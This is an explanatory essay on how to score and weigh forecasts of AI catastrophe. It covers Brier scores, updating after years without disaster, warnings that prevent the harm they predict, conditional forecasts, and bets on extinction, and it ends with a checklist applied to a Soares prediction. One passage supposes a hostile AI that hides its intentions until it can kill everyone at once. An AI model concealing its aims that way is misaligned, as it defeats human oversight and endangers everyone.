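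Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was published in 2021 and described the next five years of AI year by year. Astral Codex Ten says that he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen even though the technology arrived. That is only one social harm, so the sample is small.

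Some claims about danger are also harder to grade than claims about ability. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading points out that, unlike a test score, a claim that a model has the right goals can't be checked until something goes wrong.

The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. For an AI disaster that kills a million people, the no-change rule predicts that none will happen next year. It has been right every year so far, but it would miss the first such disaster.

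### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 10% allows for both outcomes, so it cannot be simply right or wrong. The Brier score measures how far the forecast was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

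| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the difference rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 10%, someone who says 10% can expect an average score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81). Someone who says 50% can expect 0.25, and someone who says 1% can expect 0.098. Exaggerating and playing down the risk both make the average score worse, though in this example playing it down makes it only slightly worse.

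That small gap makes forecasts of rare disasters hard to judge. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, and the 1% forecast gets the slightly better one even if the true chance was 10%.

The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95, and the experts' forecast about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, but someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is a poor average for anyone who knows something about the subject.

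### How much quiet years should change minds

Suppose one forecaster has a median of five years for some AI disaster and another has a median of fifteen. If each thinks the risk is the same every year, the annual risks are 12.9% and 4.5%. Suppose also that a reader initially considers the two forecasters equally likely to be right.

The earlier forecaster gives five quiet years a 50% probability, and the later forecaster gives them 79% (0.5 raised to the power 5/15). Five quiet years would therefore favor the later date by 79 to 50, or 61 to 39 when scaled to add up to 100.

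| What happens | Later median | Earlier median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 |
| Five quiet years | 61 | 39 |
| Ten quiet years | 72 | 28 |
| Fifteen quiet years | 80 | 20 |
| The disaster, within five years | 29 | 71 |

After five years without a disaster, a reader who started out 50% confident in the earlier forecaster should still be 39% confident, though people may well mock that forecaster. It would take about 32 years without one to bring the odds to 95 to 5 in favor of the later forecaster. A disaster within five years would not prove the earlier forecaster right, because the later one gave it a 21% chance.

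Yudkowsky's comment is a current example. If we treat five years as his median, two years and nine months without the predicted event, from February 2024 to November 2026, would shift even odds only to 56 to 44 in favour of someone with a fifteen-year median.

The results change if the risk starts near zero and rises steadily, with the same two medians. Two quiet years then move the odds to 52 to 48 in favor of the fifteen-year forecast, compared with 55 to 45 under a constant risk, because both forecasters expected the first years to be safe. Ten quiet years move the odds to 92 to 8. Someone who expects a rising risk can fairly ask for patience at first, but should give up the forecast faster once its median has passed.

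A reader should also consider that the disaster may never happen. If "five years", "fifteen years" and "never" start out equally likely, their probabilities after fifteen years without a disaster are about 8%, 31% and 62%. The fifteen-year forecast became more likely in the two-way comparison, but here it falls slightly, from 33% to 31%.

### Warnings that work

Some predictions fail because people believed them and acted to prevent the harm. In the 1990s engineers warned that many computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900, and companies and governments spent years repairing their software. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Rees reports that Pinker counts the warning among the doomsday predictions that proved false, but many of the engineers believe they prevented the damage.

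The best way to settle this kind of argument is to compare those who acted with those who did not. Several countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated. But those countries ran software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, so the comparison is imperfect. The comparison would be harder with AI, because a dangerous system released in one country could kill people in every country.

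A correct five-year forecast can look mistaken if it prompts people to reduce the risk. Suppose the annual hazard is 12.9%, which gives a median of five years, and a public warning leads to safety measures that cut it to 4.5%. The average wait for the predicted event will then be the same as if the fifteen-year forecast had been right from the start.

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it. A warning should therefore name the action it calls for and give two probabilities of disaster, one if people take that action and one if they do not. If governments do not act and no disaster follows, the forecaster cannot claim to have prevented it.

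Warnings can also bring a danger closer. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared what Google's DeepMind might do with advanced AI, and OpenAI went on to speed up the competition.

### When the condition fails

A conditional forecast has a similar weakness. Jurkovic gives about even odds of catastrophe by the end of 2030 if there is no slowdown. If AI companies do slow down, the absence of a catastrophe by then should not count for or against him, and a bet on the forecast should return both stakes.

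People may disagree about whether a forecast's condition failed. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 and had a new model by November. Someone whose forecast assumed no slowdown could say the pause broke that condition, and a critic could reply that it made little difference. They could avoid the argument by agreeing in advance that a slowdown means, for example, twelve months in which no company trains a model with more computing power than any earlier model used.

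Conditions can also make a forecast impossible to test. Someone who predicts what will happen "if companies race at full speed" can't be proved wrong if the companies go slightly slower. The remedy is to ask for an overall forecast too, which readers can score whatever the companies do.

### Bets nobody could collect

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to pay the winner of a bet on it. As long as anyone is alive to score the forecasts, a person who gave extinction a 0% chance gets a perfect Brier score.

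One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist first, so that they can spend the money before the catastrophe they predict. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter offered to give Musk $100 immediately in return for a huge sum if there was still no AGI in ten years. The commenter admitted that a dollar means almost nothing to someone so rich, so the bet would be a poor test of Musk's sincerity.

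Most forecasts imply smaller amounts. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance within ten years expects to repay a loan only half the time, so a fair repayment on $100 borrowed today would be $200 in ten years, or about 7.2% a year, ignoring ordinary interest. For someone who says 10%, as Hinton does, the fair repayment is $111, or about 1.1% a year. Lenders often charge far more than that to cover the risk that a borrower won't pay, so the effect of the forecast would be hard to see.

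People's behaviour is also weak evidence of what they believe. *Bets on an Extreme Future* considers someone who stops saving for retirement. That makes sense if humanity is about to die out, but also if AI is about to make everyone rich. A personal bet on extinction by 2040 has another flaw, because the person may die of something else first.

A better approach is to bet on something that would happen earlier or on a smaller scale. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in the 1970s, said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon instead offered him a bet on the price of raw materials. In 1980 Ehrlich picked five metals, and by 1990 their combined inflation-adjusted price had fallen, so he lost. But the result was evidence about scarcity in one decade, and almost no evidence about whether England would still exist in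 2000.

The AI version would be a bet on an event such as an AI-assisted attack that kills 50 people by 2031. Either side could collect if it won, and anyone who expects extinction soon should usually expect smaller disasters too. The exception is someone who thinks a hostile system would hide its intentions until it could kill everyone at once. That person should say so before the bet and should not later treat the absence of smaller disasters as a surprise.

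### Reasons to alarm and reasons to reassure

Pinker gave one explanation for gloomy forecasts when he accepted Rees's bet. "Moral market forces distort the odds," he wrote, because people regard pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive. A forecaster who warns of a plague that never comes still seems prudent, but dismissing one that does come may permanently destroy their credibility.

Other incentives can lead people to understate the danger. A company that sells AI has reasons to call it safe, and a government that wants investment may not welcome warnings. But the company may also want investors to think far more powerful AI is close. So a reader can't correct for self-interest by moving every forecast in the same direction.

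Another incentive may explain why AI predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher may have retired before it passes. Armstrong and Sotala give this explanation without testing it. They did test a rival idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

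One suggested exercise for judging a non-expert's argument is to imagine that the same words came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett, and ask whether they would be more or less convincing. If they would be much more or less convincing, the argument's persuasiveness depends too much on who made it.

Musk thought only Brockman would read his 2014 message, so he had less reason to perform for the public. The message is therefore good evidence that he was worried, but he worded it too loosely to show exactly what he expected.

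### The predictions people remember

That message would also be lost if a visitor to Edge had not taken a screenshot before Brockman removed it. Nobody knows how many failed predictions have been removed without anyone saving a copy.

Successful predictions get more attention than they deserve. If 1,000 people each predict five yes-or-no events by tossing coins, about 31 of them will get all five right. A journalist who interviews one of the 31 will hear a sensible explanation for each success. To avoid being misled, a reader has to count everyone who made predictions at the start, including the 969 or so who got at least one wrong.

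Even a full list of predictions can mislead. The database that Armstrong and Sotala used contains several predictions from the same people, so its 95 entries represent fewer than 95 independent opinions. Caplan says he has won all 18 of his bets that have ended. That is impressive, but he chooses which bets to offer and accept, so his record partly reflects his skill at finding people who are wrong.

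### A checklist, applied to Nate Soares

Six questions help readers judge a prediction such as the one Soares made in October 2026, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade."

1. What has to happen? The interviewer had asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, so the natural reading is extinction. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count. But "we don't have a decade" could also mean that people lose control within ten years and die later, and Soares should say which he meant.

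2. When does the window close, and how likely is the event? The window closes in October 2036. "More than 50%" covers both 51% and 95%, and if humanity survives, those forecasts would score 0.26 and 0.90. He should give one number.

3. Does the forecast depend on anything? He stated no condition. His institute campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it would help to know whether his figure already includes the chance that the campaign succeeds. If it does not, a halt would void the forecast.

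4. Could anyone ever declare it right? Nobody could if he means extinction. An interviewer should ask for his probability of a smaller event with an earlier date, such as a million deaths caused by AI before the end of 2031.

5. What does the forecaster gain, and how good is his record? Alarm helps an institute that campaigns against superintelligence, although people who are sincerely alarmed are also the most likely to work there. Yudkowsky, who founded it, gave dates in the past that were too early, but those were not Soares's forecasts. A record on AI's abilities would in any case be weak evidence about deaths.

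6. How much should quiet years count against it? Compare an even chance of extinction in ten years with Hinton's 10%, starting from even odds between the two and assuming constant hazards. Five quiet years would move the odds to 57 to 43 in favour of Hinton's figure. If humanity is still here in October 2036, they will be 64 to 36.
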